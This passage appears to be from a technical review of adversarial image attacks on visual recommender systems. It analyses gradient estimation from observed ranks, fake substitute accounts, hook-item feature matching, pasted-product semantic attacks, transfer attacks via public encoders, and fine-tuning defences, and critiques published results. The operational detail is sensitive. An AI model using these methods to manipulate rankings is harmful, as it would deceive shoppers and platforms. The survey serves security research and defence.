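Adding up the estimates from successive steps also improves accuracy. If the feature changes were equally likely to point in any direction, 32 probes would capture 1/64 of the gradient's squared length, and the cosine of the angle between the estimated and true gradients would be about 0.13. Each step draws new probes, so under VBPR the correct parts of the estimates accumulate while the errors partly cancel. The sum of 20 estimates would have a cosine of about 0.49. Solving one system with all 640 probes would raise it only slightly, to 0.56.

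### Why 2,048 probes failed

With 2,048 probes per step, the attack failed to raise the hit rate at all, even though more probes should give a better estimate. Cohen and colleagues attribute this to overfitting. They argue that each set of 2,048 probes has its own exact solution, which may not hold for other probes, whereas taking the smallest solution from fewer probes acts as regularisation, which limits how closely the estimate fits chance features of the sample.

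This explanation is incomplete. If the observed scores were exact and the head locally linear, any 2,048 independent probes would give the same solution, namely the true $g$, and there would be nothing to overfit. The account works only if $\Delta s$ contains errors. Nakkiran derives what happens then, for $m$ random Gaussian directions in $K$ dimensions and errors of variance $\sigma^2$:

$$\mathbb{E}\,\lVert \hat{x}-g^{\top} \rVert^2 \approx \Big(1-\frac{m}{K}\Big)\lVert g \rVert^2 + \sigma^2\,\frac{m}{K-m} \qquad (m<K)$$

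The first term is the part of the gradient that the probes missed, and it shrinks steadily as $m$ grows. The second is the effect of the errors. With 2,048 features, $\sigma^2$ is multiplied by 0.016 at 32 probes, by 1 at 1,024 and by 2,047 at 2,047. The last few probes are almost combinations of the earlier ones, so solving for the little they add means dividing by numbers close to zero. *Analysis of Interpolating Regression Models and the Double Descent Phenomenon* (McKelvey, 2023) also traces the peak in the error to the smallest singular value of the matrix. On this analysis, Cohen and colleagues chose almost the worst possible number of probes. Past the peak, more probes help again, and at 4,096 the multiplier would be back to about 1.

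The errors most likely came from the rankings. The failure occurred in an experiment on Clothing with VBPR, where the attacker saw only ranks, which are whole numbers and only roughly proportional to scores. Curvature cannot be the cause because the head is linear. Repeating the run with exact scores would show whether the rankings were the cause, since 2,048 probes should then recover $g$ up to rounding error and the attack should match the white-box one. Cohen and colleagues do not report such a run.

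$\Delta F$ may also be worse conditioned than a random matrix. They argue that it is almost surely invertible, citing a theorem about matrices whose entries are randomly $+1$ or $-1$, but the rows of $\Delta F$ come from a neural network and may be much closer to linearly dependent. Even if $\Delta F$ is invertible, inverting it can enormously magnify small errors.

### Recovering scores from ranks

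Few platforms show customers a predicted score, but all of them show an order. To convert a rank $r$ into a usable score, Cohen and colleagues assume that all the probes' scores fall within a narrow range, because the probes are nearly the same picture. Over a narrow range, competing items should be spread fairly evenly, so rank and score are related by a straight line:

$$s = a\Big(1-\frac{r}{N}\Big)+b$$

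Here $N$ is the number of items in the catalogue, not the number of pixel values. The attacker does not know $a$ or $b$ but does not need them. The linear system uses only differences between scores, so $b$ cancels, and the sign step ignores scale, so $a$ can be set to 1, which gives $s = 1 - r/N$. For the same reasons, the attacker does not need $N$ either and can enter the number of places each probe moved the item.

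Cohen and colleagues compared this straight-line conversion with one that assumed normally distributed scores and used their actual standard deviation. The straight line worked better in their initial experiments. They suggest that the other conversion is inconsistent because the probes' scores are not quite normal.

The conversion should work best in the middle of the ranking, where scores are so close together that a tiny change moves an item past many others. Near the top, neighbouring scores may be so far apart that most probes leave the rank unchanged and yield no information.

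### A substitute user for lists that end early

Many platforms cut off the recommendation list long before the end of the catalogue. A newly uploaded item usually ranks below the cut-off, so the attacker cannot observe its rank. Cohen and colleagues get around this with a substitute account $u'$, which has the same history as the target user $u$ plus one extra item $i'$. The extra item must raise the promoted item $i$ high enough to appear in the list shown to $u'$.

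To find a suitable $i'$, the attacker creates an account whose only interaction is with the promoted item and picks from that account's top recommendations. One additional purchase usually does not change the list enough. The attacker then creates another account, $u(i')$, whose only interaction is with $i'$, and runs several attack steps on it until the promoted item becomes visible to $u'$.

The gradient measured on $u'$ is slightly off, because it partly reflects $i'$. If each item in a history contributes equally to the user's gradient, and $u$ has $n$ items, then $g_{u'} = (n\,g_u + g_{u(i')})/(n+1)$. Solving for the target's gradient gives the correction in the paper:

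$$g_u = \frac{(n+1)\,g_{u'} - g_{u(i')}}{n}$$

Once the promoted item appears in the target's own visible list, the attack continues on $u$ directly.

The equal-contribution rule is a guess made without knowledge of the head, and it does not fit VBPR especially well. VBPR learns each user vector in training instead of computing it from the user's history with a formula. The platform therefore has to train on a new account before showing it personalised results, and even an exact copy of someone's history may not produce an identical vector.

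### What each kind of feedback achieves

The table compares these attacks with the white-box results, again using 100 random user–item pairs per row. Each cell gives HR@1 followed by HR@20. The grey-box attacks used 32 probes in each of 20 steps, for a total of 640 image updates. In the last column, the attacker saw only the top 1% of the ranking, about 4,550 items on Clothing and 2,250 on Electronics.

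| Catalogue | Head | Full white-box | Scores visible | Full ranking visible | Top 1% visible |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clothing | VBPR | 0.79 / 0.91 | 0.43 / 0.58 | 0.41 / 0.53 | 0.23 / 0.23 |
| Clothing | DeepStyle | 0.73 / 0.83 | 0.39 / 0.52 | 0.42 / 0.54 | 0.10 / 0.10 |
| Electronics | VBPR | 0.45 / 0.60 | 0.15 / 0.27 | 0.14 / 0.27 | 0.47 / 0.50 |
| Electronics | DeepStyle | 0.53 / 0.66 | 0.18 / 0.29 | 0.20 / 0.29 | 0.20 / 0.20 |

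The attack is much less effective when the attacker doesn't know the head. With VBPR, HR@20 falls from 0.91 to 0.58 on Clothing and from 0.60 to 0.27 on Electronics. Even so, a random item that had practically no chance of being seen reaches the target's top 20 in more than half of the Clothing cases. Hiding the scores gives a platform almost no protection if it still shows the full ranking, since chance could explain the difference between the two middle columns. Shortening the visible list helps on Clothing, where it reduces HR@20 to less than half.

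The results for VBPR on Electronics are hard to explain. The attacker who sees the top 1% of the ranking gets the item to first place in 47 of 100 cases, and the attacker who can read every parameter does so in 45, a difference too small to be meaningful with samples of 100. But the attacker who sees the complete ranking succeeds in only 14. That attacker could ignore everything below the top 1% and proceed in the same way, so the extra information should not hurt, and a gap of 33 points is far too large to be chance.

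The published conference paper and the earlier preprint by Cohen and colleagues give the same figures without comment, and the text even states that the white-box attack outperforms all the others. The preliminary steps on $u(i')$ might be in addition to the usual 20, which would give the partial-ranking attack a larger pixel budget, but the other three rows should then show the same effect. A mistake in the table is at least as likely, so the Electronics figure is not good evidence that an attacker can do without most of the ranking.

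### Trading probes against steps

An attacker can use more probes per step or take more steps. On the Clothing dataset, with VBPR and a visible ranking, 64 probes per step reached a hit rate of about 0.5 after 8 steps, or 512 uploads. With 16 probes per step, reaching the same rate took 15 steps but only 240 uploads. Using fewer probes leaves more noise in the picture because each additional step can move every pixel by another unit.

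These figures are surprising given the table, where 640 uploads on the same catalogue and head achieved 0.53. Either the extra 400 uploads improved the result very little, or the two experiments sampled different user–item pairs. Either way, 640 is one setting that Cohen and colleagues tried, not a minimum.

With 64 probes per step, items that started in the target user's top thousand climbed fastest. But after 20 steps, or 1,280 uploads per item, the attack had also brought most of the items that started below rank 100,000 to the top of the user's list.

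### One customer, a segment or everybody

All of these results concern one known person, whose purchase history the attacker has copied into a fake account. Few sellers would do this for a single customer, although Cohen and colleagues suggest that an opinion leader might be worth the effort.

In the segment attacks, Cohen and colleagues gave the fake account a single purchase, picked at random from the promoted item's category. They measured success on real customers who had interacted with the purchased item. The attacker never sees these customers. A seller who knows the market could probably choose a better purchase than a random one. For the population attack, they used 200 mock users and tested the result on 1,000 random real users. Reading the promoted item's rank for all 200 accounts takes many requests to the recommender but no additional changes to the picture.

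Even with white-box access, both kinds of attack had hit rates of roughly 0.25 or less, much lower than attacks on known individuals. When the attacker could see only the top 1% of the ranking, the population attack put the item into the top 20 for about 1.6% of all users.

That may still be the most attractive result for a seller. On Clothing, 1.6% is about 2,000 people, about 360 times as many as random placement would reach. An attack on a known individual reaches only one person, though it succeeds about half the time when the ranking is visible.

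### Whether a seller could change a picture 640 times

Each query requires replacing the photo on a live listing, waiting for the platform to recompute its features and the ranking, and reading off the item's new position. A query to an image classifier, by comparison, takes a fraction of a second. If each upload takes an hour, 640 uploads in sequence take nearly four weeks. If the platform refreshes its rankings only once a day, they take 21 months. Large sellers often upload pictures through an automated interface, so the waiting time is a bigger obstacle than the labour, though the platform may also limit how often a picture can change.

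An attacker could shorten the wait by running probes in parallel. Under VBPR, a user's $g$ is the same for every item, so 32 listings could each carry one probe, and the whole attack would need about 20 refreshes. But dozens of nearly identical listings would be conspicuous. Many attacks on classifiers also depend on long series of very similar queries, which can number in the tens of thousands when the attacker sees only labels, according to *Enhancing Stateful Detection of Adversarial Attacks with Soft-labels' Temporality* (2026).

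Live rankings are also noisier than those in the experiments, where the trained models stayed fixed and only the picture affected the item's position. On a real marketplace, new competing products, customer clicks and model retraining can each move an item more places than a faint probe does. With only 32 probes, the estimator does not magnify such errors much, but they would still obscure the effect of very small probes. The attacker would have to use larger pixel changes or average repeated measurements, which would require even more uploads.

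The attack therefore looks feasible on a platform that ranks new pictures within minutes and lets sellers edit them freely, but hardly worthwhile on one that updates overnight. It is more worthwhile for a seller with many products. Against a linear head like VBPR's, an estimate of $g$ learned on one product works for all of them until the platform retrains, so 640 uploads spread over 100 products average 6.4 each.

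## Promoting an item with the extractor alone

A seller who cannot see an item's score or rank cannot estimate $g$, the head's share of the gradient, but can still compute the extractor's Jacobian $J$ and multiply it by a guess at $g$. Liu and Larson tested one such guess. On the same items, they also ran attacks by an insider who knows the real head and by a seller who knows nothing about the model.

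### One cold item among a thousand good matches

The experiments used men's clothing from Amazon (34,244 users and 110,636 items) and Tradesy, a second-hand fashion site (33,864 users and 326,393 items). From each dataset, Liu and Larson set aside 1,000 cold items, which nobody had interacted with. For every user, a first-stage recommender that uses only past behaviour picked 1,000 candidates. Liu and Larson then added one held-out item that the user had chosen and one cold item. A second-stage ranker that uses images ordered all 1,002 items, once with the cold item's original photo and once with a manipulated one.

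The metric is HR@5 averaged over all users and all cold items, so it measures promotion to the whole user population. Random ranking would give 0.005. Unattacked cold items score lower because they compete with items that already suit the user.

Three rankers took the second-stage role:

- AlexRank has no trained head. It scores an item by how close its features lie to those of the items $I_u$ in the user's history, $s_{u,i} = -\frac{1}{|I_u|}\sum_{j \in I_u} \lVert f(p_i)-f(p_j)\rVert^2$. The features come from AlexNet, an early ImageNet classifier.
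- VBPR has its usual form, but without the visual bias and with 100 visual dimensions.
- DVBPR, a deep version of VBPR, trains the image network $\Phi$ itself on the platform's interactions and scores an item as $\theta_u^{\top}\Phi(p_i)$. Nobody outside the platform can download this network, so an attack that uses it assumes leaked weights.

### The insider attack

The insider attack (INSA) looks for a perturbation within the budget that maximises the summed preference of all users. For the two rankers with trained user vectors, the objectives are

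$$\text{VBPR:}\ \max_{\delta} \sum_{u} \theta_u^{\top} E f(p+\delta) \qquad\quad \text{DVBPR:}\ \max_{\delta} \sum_{u} \exp\!\big(\theta_u^{\top}\Phi(p+\delta)\big)$$

Under VBPR, the sum equals the number of users times $\bar\theta^{\top} E f(p+\delta)$, where $\bar\theta$ is the average user vector. The insider therefore pushes every picture in the same direction in feature space, towards the average taste, which lowers the item's score for users with the opposite taste. The exponential in the DVBPR objective gives more weight to users who already score the item highly. Cohen and colleagues achieved something similar by taking steps for a user a quarter of the way down their list.

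Against AlexRank, the summed score simplifies to

$$\sum_u s_u = -\lvert U\rvert\,\lVert f(p+\delta)-c\rVert^2 + \text{constant}$$

where $\lvert U\rvert$ is the number of users and $c$ is the average, over users, of the mean features of their past items. Here the insider pulls the picture's features towards a single fixed point.

### The expert attack and its hook item

The expert attack (EXPA) also pulls the features towards a fixed point, but one that an outsider can find. The attacker picks a hook item, a product that visibly sells well, and solves

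$$\min_{\lVert\delta\rVert_\infty \le \varepsilon} \lVert f(p+\delta) - f(p_{\text{hook}})\rVert_2$$

Write $d = f(p_{\text{hook}}) - f(p+\delta)$ for the remaining gap. By the chain rule, the distance falls fastest in the direction

$$-\nabla_{\delta}\lVert d\rVert_2 = \frac{d^{\top}}{\lVert d\rVert_2}\,J$$

The true score gradient is $gJ$, so EXPA replaces $g$ with $d^{\top}/\lVert d\rVert_2$. This amounts to guessing that users like whatever distinguishes the hook from the item.

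With a linear head, moving an item's features a fraction $t$ of the way to the hook's changes user $u$'s score by $t\,g_u d$, which is $t$ times the gap between the hook's visual score and the item's. The attack therefore raises the item's score for users who prefer the hook's picture and lowers it for users who prefer the item's own. In the earlier two-pixel example, a hook whose features differ from the item's by $(1,0,1)$ leads to the correct step, while one that differs by $(0,1,0)$ lowers the score.

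An item whose image features match the hook's perfectly gets only the hook's visual score. Under VBPR, a best-seller also ranks high because of its learned popularity and collaborative terms, which no picture can transfer. Under DVBPR, the picture determines the whole score, so an item with the hook's exact features would rank where the hook does.

Liu and Larson used the most frequently chosen item in each dataset as the hook: Levi's 501 jeans on Amazon and a grey coat on Tradesy. They let each pixel change by up to 32 units on the 0–255 scale, compared with 20 in Cohen and colleagues' attack. Liu and Larson consider such strong attacks realistic because large platforms cannot check every picture by hand. EXPA ran for 5,000 iterations per picture. The attacker does this on their own computer and uploads only the finished image.

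### The semantic attack

A seller without the extractor can move an item's features towards the hook's by including the hook in the item's picture. Liu and Larson tested a version of this semantic attack called c-SEMA, in which they pasted a shrunken photo of the hook beside the item, with a caption such as "match your jeans". A more natural version would show a person wearing both products. They made an example of this by hand but did not test it, because they would have had to edit 1,000 photos.

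The semantic attack adds no noise that could spoil the image or that a filter could remove. It also does not depend on which extractor the platform runs, as long as the extractor responds to what the picture shows.

### Results on Amazon and Tradesy

The table gives HR@5. The last row shows the held-out item that the user really chose, with no attack under way.

| | Amazon AlexRank | Amazon VBPR | Amazon DVBPR | Tradesy AlexRank | Tradesy VBPR | Tradesy DVBPR |
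|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Honest photo | 0.0011 | 0.0017 | 0.0010 | 0.0003 | 0.0022 | 0.0011 |
| INSA | 0.8296 | 0.2678 | 0.7211 | 0.9399 | 0.0783 | 0.2711 |
| EXPA | 0.0036 | 0.0150 | 0.0646 | 0.0002 | 0.0048 | 0.0384 |
| c-SEMA | 0.0017 | 0.0027 | 0.0181 | 0.0000 | 0.0048 | 0.0005 |
| Held-out item | 0.0187 | 0.0191 | 0.0195 | 0.0338 | 0.0241 | 0.0234 |

Under VBPR on Amazon, an average cold (unsold) item with an unaltered photo appears in the top five recommendations of about 60 users. That number rises to about 90 with c-SEMA, 510 with EXPA and 9,200 with INSA. With EXPA, a random cold item appears in a user's top five almost as often as an item the user later chose.

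EXPA does much better against DVBPR, but there it uses the platform's own network. The VBPR and AlexRank columns apply to an attacker who has only downloaded a public extractor. Distance to the hook is probably also a better guide to an item's ranking under DVBPR, because the platform trained all 100 of DVBPR's features to predict preferences. AlexNet's features describe much that VBPR's matrix $E$ may ignore, and EXPA uses part of the allowed pixel change to match those features too.

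The smallest differences in the table may not be reliable. When EXPA or c-SEMA pictures replaced the original ones under VBPR on Amazon, the held-out item's hit rate rose from 0.0191 to 0.0198. Moving a competing item up the list cannot raise that rate, so the runs probably differed in something besides the pictures. This matters little for EXPA's gain of 0.0133, but it may affect how to interpret c-SEMA's gain of only 0.0010.

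INSA's result for VBPR on Tradesy also looks wrong as an upper bound. The attack is supposed to raise the average score, yet Liu and Larson report that it fell by 0.79, while EXPA raised it by 1.60. Either the optimisation failed or the table has a sign error. If the optimisation failed, a competent insider could do better than 0.0783.

Average scores are a poor guide to whether an item reaches the top of the list. Under DVBPR on Amazon, EXPA and c-SEMA raised the average score by almost the same amount (4.80 and 4.82), but EXPA's hit rate was more than three times c-SEMA's. An item needs a large gain for a particular user to enter that user's top five, so a small gain for every user can leave it just outside every list.

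### Why the hook fails

On Tradesy, EXPA slightly lowered the hit rate under AlexRank, and c-SEMA lowered it under both AlexRank and DVBPR. Liu and Larson attribute this to the hook, a grey coat that had a rather low hit rate itself. An item can have the most interactions on a site even if its picture doesn't rank well for most users.

The AlexRank results show how much the choice of hook matters. INSA and EXPA work in almost the same way on AlexRank, since both use a known extractor to pull the features towards one point. But INSA reached 0.8296 on Amazon and EXPA reached 0.0036, so nearly all of the difference in results comes from where that point lies.

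The insider's point $c$ is the average of the points for all items that users have bought. For any target point $h$, the average squared distance to these items is $\lVert h-c\rVert^2$ plus a constant that measures how widely they spread. A photo of jeans, like other natural photos, has many peculiarities that place it far from $c$. A picture moved close to $c$ by added noise can therefore outrank natural photos for most users.

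An outsider might be able to estimate that centre, $c$, by averaging the features of public photos of best-selling products. Liu and Larson did not try this. If it worked, an attacker who knew only the extractor could do nearly as well against AlexRank as one with full access. The estimate should help less against VBPR, whose linear score is highest at the extremes of feature space.

### Perturbation budget and embedding length

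Liu and Larson varied the pixel budget on 100 of the cold items. These are the HR@5 values on Amazon:

| Ranker | Attack | Honest photo | ε = 4 | ε = 8 | ε = 16 | ε = 32 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| VBPR | INSA | 0.0018 | 0.2932 | 0.3159 | 0.3498 | 0.3599 |
| VBPR | EXPA | 0.0018 | 0.0008 | 0.0075 | 0.0135 | 0.0167 |
| DVBPR | INSA | 0.0007 | 0.0049 | 0.0391 | 0.3706 | 0.7039 |
| DVBPR | EXPA | 0.0007 | 0.0021 | 0.0088 | 0.0313 | 0.0554 |

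They conclude that most attacks do not need a large perturbation. That holds for the insider against VBPR, who does about 18 times as well with 4 units per pixel as EXPA does with 32. At 4 units, EXPA leaves the item worse off than its unaltered photo does, so an attacker who has to guess the direction of the perturbation must also accept more visible noise.

More noise does not help when the hook is bad. Under AlexRank on Amazon, EXPA's hit rate stayed at about 0.0036 at every budget, presumably because the features had already come close to those of the jeans. On Tradesy, it fell from 0.0020 at 4 units to zero at 8 and above, compared with 0.0054 for the unaltered photos. Under VBPR on Tradesy, EXPA doubled the hit rate over all 1,000 items, but on the same subset it reached only 0.0009 at the full budget, against 0.0025 for the unaltered photos. Its apparent success there therefore depends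 heavily on which items the attacker promotes.

Liu and Larson also found that models with fewer visual dimensions tended to be more vulnerable. They tested VBPR with 20, 50 and 100 dimensions and DVBPR with 10 to 100, keeping the attack settings the same. With few dimensions, users' taste vectors can differ in fewer ways, so one picture probably suits more of them at once. The original VBPR, by He and McAuley, used about 20 dimensions, which suggests that the main results, with 100, understate the risk to a compact model. Adversarial training of the VBPR head and moderate image compression did not reliably stop the attacks.

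### Changing the class label instead

Many public extractors are image classifiers with the last layer removed. In *TAaMR*, Di Noia, Malitesta and Merra (2020) proposed an attack that uses the complete classifier. The attacker picks a category the system rarely recommends, such as socks, and a popular one, such as running shoes. The attacker then uses FGSM or PGD to perturb the sock pictures so that the classifier labels them as running shoes.

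This too replaces $g$ with a guess. The last layer computes a value $w_k^{\top} f + b_k$ for each class $k$ and converts these values into probabilities $\pi_k$. To make target class $c$ more likely, the attack moves the features along

$$\frac{\partial \log \pi_c}{\partial f} = \Big(w_c - \sum_k \pi_k w_k\Big)^{\top}$$

The vector on the right separates running shoes from the other ImageNet classes. It reflects what shoppers like only through the attacker's choice of class.

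A label also changes abruptly at a boundary, while a ranking score changes continuously and differs between users. Suppose the classifier assigns the label "running shoe" whenever the second feature exceeds the first, and the head is $g = (2,-1,1)$, as in the two-pixel example. Moving the features from $(1,\,0.9,\,0)$ to $(1,\,1.1,\,0)$ changes the label to "running shoe" but lowers the user's score from 1.1 to 0.9. The features can also cross the boundary while remaining far from those of any real running shoe.

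In *An Empirical Study of DNNs Robustification Inefficacy in Protecting Visual Recommenders*, Anelli, Di Noia and colleagues (2020) also found that an attack can be better at changing labels but worse at promoting items. On Amazon women's clothing, they compared PGD with the Carlini–Wagner attack, which looks for the smallest change that flips the label. Carlini–Wagner succeeded on 89% of the pictures and PGD on 85%. Under VBPR, however, the average number of attacked items in a user's top 20 fell from 0.44 to 0.41 with Carlini–Wagner and rose to 0.91 with PGD.

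Anelli and colleagues argue that the size of the feature change explains the attack's effect better than the success rate. When they doubled PGD's budget from 4 to 8 units on Amazon men's clothing, the success rate rose only from 97% to 100%, but the mean squared feature change grew 3.7-fold and the count of attacked items rose from 1.09 to 1.57.

Their figures show, though, that the size of the feature change does not alone determine the result. FGSM with 8 units changed the features by nearly the same amount as PGD with 4, yet the count was 0.61, slightly below the 0.64 without an attack. The direction of the change matters too, as the formula $g_u(f(p')-f(p))$ implies. These experiments also retrained the recommender on the altered pictures, so they measure poisoning as much as evasion.

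Liu and Larson tested TAaMR without retraining. They computed the noise on AlexNet and targeted the most popular class in each dataset, T-shirts on Amazon and suits on Tradesy. The table shows the change in HR@5 relative to the unmodified photo.

| | Amazon AlexRank | Amazon VBPR | Amazon DVBPR | Tradesy AlexRank | Tradesy VBPR | Tradesy DVBPR |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| TAaMR with FGSM | −0.0010 | +0.0014 | +0.0070 | −0.0002 | +0.0183 | −0.0008 |
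| TAaMR with PGD | +0.0100 | −0.0011 | −0.0005 | +0.0019 | −0.0014 | −0.0004 |
| EXPA | +0.0025 | +0.0133 | +0.0636 | −0.0001 | +0.0026 | +0.0373 |

They conclude that attacks on the ranker are the greater threat. The DVBPR columns are not a fair comparison, because EXPA had DVBPR's own network and TAaMR relied on noise made for a different one. The better TAaMR variant beat EXPA in three of the four AlexRank and VBPR columns. But in all four, one variant raised the hit rate and the other lowered it, and an attacker without feedback could not have known which to use.

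*Adversarial Machine Learning in Recommender Systems* (Merra, 2021) also reports mixed results from running TAaMR and INSA against the same trained VBPR models. On Amazon men's clothing, INSA raised the attacked items' top-50 hit rate by 187%, while TAaMR lowered it by 16%. On Pinterest pictures, TAaMR raised the hit rate by 83% and INSA by 21%, although INSA increased the average score more. The test covered 20 items per dataset, so a few unusual pictures could account for the reversal.

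The two groups disagree about how much TAaMR's attacker has to know. Liu and Larson call it an insider attack because they computed the most popular class from the platform's training data. Merra treats it as an outsider's attack because platforms often show which products are popular. Merra's view seems more realistic, since a clothing seller can guess that T-shirts are popular without access to the platform's data.

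### What the extractor adds without queries

EXPA and c-SEMA use the same hook, so comparing them shows roughly how much access to the extractor helps. Under VBPR on Amazon, it raises the hit rate from 0.0027 to 0.0150. On Tradesy, it makes no difference, and both attacks reach 0.0048. Knowing the head as well multiplies the hit rate by another 18 on Amazon and by 16 on Tradesy, so most of an insider's advantage comes from the head's information about what users like.

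EXPA's result also came from an easier test. It reached 1.5% of users on Amazon, close to the 1.6% that Cohen and colleagues' population attack reached, but EXPA's item only had to beat a short list, while theirs had to beat the whole catalogue. Cohen and colleagues also tried copying a popular item's photo as a baseline, which is in effect a perfect EXPA attack because the feature distance is zero, and the hit rate stayed near zero. Their samples of 100 user–item pairs were too small to measure a rate of 1 or 2%, but large enough to detect a higher one.

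EXPA's main attraction is that it needs no fake accounts or trial uploads, so a seller can apply it to a whole catalogue before listing anything. An extra 450 users per item could be worth that small effort. The main danger for the seller is a bad hook, and a little feedback would greatly reduce it. A seller who can see even a rough rank could make one picture for each of ten hooks, upload them in turn and keep the best. That would take ten uploads, compared with the 640 that Cohen and colleagues used to estimate the gradient for a single user.

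## Public extractors as stand-ins for hidden, fine-tuned or multimodal systems

EXPA, the hook attack, works without scores or ranks, but it still needs the platform's own extractor. Many attackers will have only something close to it. Mercari fine-tuned a public model on its own listings, and other platforms may not say which model they use. The attacker then optimises the picture on whatever model they can download and hopes the deployed network responds the same way. Security researchers call this a transfer attack and the downloaded model a surrogate.

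### What a mismatch does to a pixel step

Let $J$ be the Jacobian of the attacker's copy and $J + D$ that of the deployed network, for the same picture. Suppose the attacker knows $g$ and takes the usual sign step along $gJ$. To a first approximation, the deployed score changes by

$$\varepsilon\,(gJ + gD)\cdot\mathrm{sign}(gJ) \;\ge\; \varepsilon\,\big(\lVert gJ\rVert_1 - \lVert gD\rVert_1\big)$$

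where $\lVert\cdot\rVert_1$ is the sum of the absolute values. The step therefore still raises the score if the mismatch in the pixel gradient is smaller, in total, than the gradient on the attacker's copy.

In the two-pixel example, $gJ = (1,-2)$. If fine-tuning turns the true pixel gradient into $(-0.5,\,-1.5)$, the attacker still brightens the first pixel and darkens the second. With a step of 0.01, the score rises by $-0.005 + 0.015 = 0.01$, half the rise from the best step of that size.

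Feedback from the platform could correct part of the mismatch. Cohen and colleagues' estimator compares observed score changes with feature changes in the attacker's own copy of the extractor. Suppose that, for small changes to the picture, the deployed feature changes are a fixed linear function of the public ones, $\Delta F' = \Delta F A$. Then $\Delta s = \Delta F A g^{\top}$, so the attacker estimates $A g^{\top}$ instead of $g^{\top}$. Backpropagating this estimate through the public copy gives $gA^{\top}J$, which equals the deployed pixel gradient. This expectation is untested in Cohen and colleagues' experiments, because they gave their attacker the correct extractor.

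EXPA gets no feedback, but using a picture as its target helps because different networks can each extract features from the same picture, whereas a feature vector from one network is meaningless in another. If a picture is altered so that its features in one network resemble those of a photo of jeans, its features in another network may also resemble that photo's.

### Attacks that need only the encoder

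Most evidence on surrogates comes from computer vision, where an extractor is usually called an encoder. The three attacks below start from a public encoder and require no knowledge of the model built on top of it. Their tests covered image classification and, in some cases, retrieval, object detection or segmentation, but not recommenders.

*Downstream-agnostic Adversarial Examples* (Zhou, Hu and colleagues, 2023) introduced AdvEncoder, which adds the same noise pattern to every image. A generator learns a pattern that pushes each image's features away from their original position and disturbs fine texture, on which image networks rely heavily. The noise changes each pixel by at most 10 units on the 0–255 scale. Zhou and colleagues attacked fourteen encoders pretrained on ImageNet, with an average success rate per encoder between 67% and 83%. With one encoder, the noise also cut image-search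 accuracy on a set of everyday photos from 74% to 22%.

*Downstream Transfer Attack*, by Zheng, Ma and colleagues (2024), computes separate noise for each image. It targets vision transformers, which cut an image into patches and carry a vector, or token, for each patch through a stack of layers. With $f^k_t(p)$ as token $t$ at layer $k$ and $T$ as the set of tokens, the attack minimises

$$\frac{1}{|T|}\sum_{t\in T}\cos\big(f^k_t(p),\,f^k_t(p+\delta)\big)$$

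by taking small sign steps. It tries the first layer, and if the average similarity stays above 0.25, it searches the middle and deep layers for the four that are easiest to disturb.

Both attacks move the features away from where they started, without aiming for a particular direction. This is enough to make a classifier fail but not to promote an item, because a large feature change in an arbitrary direction is about as likely to lower the item's score for a user as to raise it.

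A third attack chooses the destination and is therefore more relevant to promotion. Lei, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Targeted Downstream-Agnostic Attack*, select a "threat image" $p_{\text{threat}}$ and train a generator $G$ to minimise

$$2\,\lVert f(p+G(p)) - f(p_{\text{threat}})\rVert_2 + \lVert G(p)\rVert_2$$

The first term is EXPA's objective with the threat image as the hook, and the second keeps the noise small. EXPA runs thousands of iterations for every picture, while a trained generator produces the noise for a new picture in one pass, so a seller with a large catalogue would save a lot of computation by using the generator.

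### Success before and after fine-tuning

Zheng and colleagues tested their attack on three encoders and ten classification tasks, again changing each pixel value by at most 10 units. After full fine-tuning, the models misclassified 93.11% of the attacked images on average, including some they would have got wrong without the attack. The error rate was 95.22% with LoRA and 95.32% with AdaptFormer, which both leave the public weights unchanged and train small additions to them.

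The difference is much larger on some tasks than on average. When DINO, an encoder pretrained on ImageNet photos, was adapted to recognise house numbers, the attack caused errors on 90.28% of the house-number images with AdaptFormer and 78.00% with LoRA, but only 37.09% after full fine-tuning. A public model may therefore be a better surrogate for attackers when the platform trains only a small set of added weights than when it retrains every weight.

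Lei and colleagues tested their targeted attack on ten small encoders pretrained on CIFAR10, a set of tiny photos in ten classes. They trained classifiers on the frozen encoders, then fine-tuned six of the encoders too. The table gives the percentage of attacked pictures that the classifier put in the same class as the threat image. The task is STL10, another set of photos in ten classes, and each figure is an average over three image collections used to train the generator.

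| Encoder's training method | Frozen | Fine-tuned |
|---|---|---|
| SupCon | 100.00 | 99.99 |
| SimCLR | 99.99 | 99.77 |
| NNCLR | 99.93 | 99.23 |
| ReSSL | 99.64 | 84.26 |
| SwAV | 100.00 | 99.85 |
| VIbCReg | 100.00 | 100.00 |

Fine-tuning made a real difference only for ReSSL. Lei and colleagues explain that a pretrained encoder is already close to convergence, so further training mostly changes the classifier on top of it.

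The test favoured the attacker, though. CIFAR10 and STL10 share nine of their ten classes, so the encoders had little to relearn. The six fine-tuned encoders were also the easiest to attack on STL10 when frozen. The other four had averages between 69% and 98%. Lei and colleagues do not give the size of the pixel budget, so their success rates are hard to compare with those of other attacks.

A class label is also an easier target than a high rank, and even for labels the success rate depended on the task. Average success on frozen encoders was 60.83% when the generator was trained on CIFAR10 and the classifier had to recognise animals.

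Lei and colleagues' retrieval test is closer to a recommender such as AlexRank, which ranks items by feature distance. Their success rates averaged between 80% and nearly 100%, depending on the datasets. However, they attacked the query picture, whereas a seller's picture is one of the items being searched and needs to come up for many users with different purchase histories.

The attack also worked on CLIP, the model family that Airbnb and Netflix use, with success rates from 67.67% to 100% across nine dataset combinations. This suggests that larger encoders are vulnerable too, although the test used a smaller version of CLIP than the checkpoint Airbnb names.

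### When the surrogate is a different encoder

Lei and colleagues also trained the generator on one encoder and used it to attack others. All the encoders had the same architecture and training images, but different training methods. The average success rate on the other eight encoders was about 81% with SimCLR as the surrogate and about 56% with SwAV.

Results varied widely between pairs of encoders. Noise made for SimCLR worked on 99.87% of images against SwAV but only 19.59% against VIbCReg. Noise made for SwAV worked on only 3.61% of images against VIbCReg. An attacker without feedback could not tell how well their noise would transfer. Even a rough rank would let them compare several encoders, just as it would several hooks.

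These results support the idea that a target picture transfers better between extractors than a target feature vector. But they probably overstate what an attacker could achieve against an unknown commercial extractor, which is likely to differ in architecture and training data too.

### Fine-tuning as a defence

A platform can also fine-tune its model to make the public copy less useful to attackers, but training only the head to resist attacks does not achieve this. Zhou, Li and colleagues tested that defence on a traffic-sign classifier in *Securely Fine-tuning Pre-trained Encoders Against Adversarial Examples* (2024), and AdvEncoder and a similar attack still succeeded more than half the time on average. They call the situation "quasi-white-box" because the attacker can read most of the defender's network.

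The Gen-AF method therefore changes the encoder as well. It trains the encoder on attacked images at a very low learning rate, with a penalty that preserves the relative positions of clean images in feature space. To recover accuracy, it then uses ordinary images to retrain the layers that matter least for robustness.

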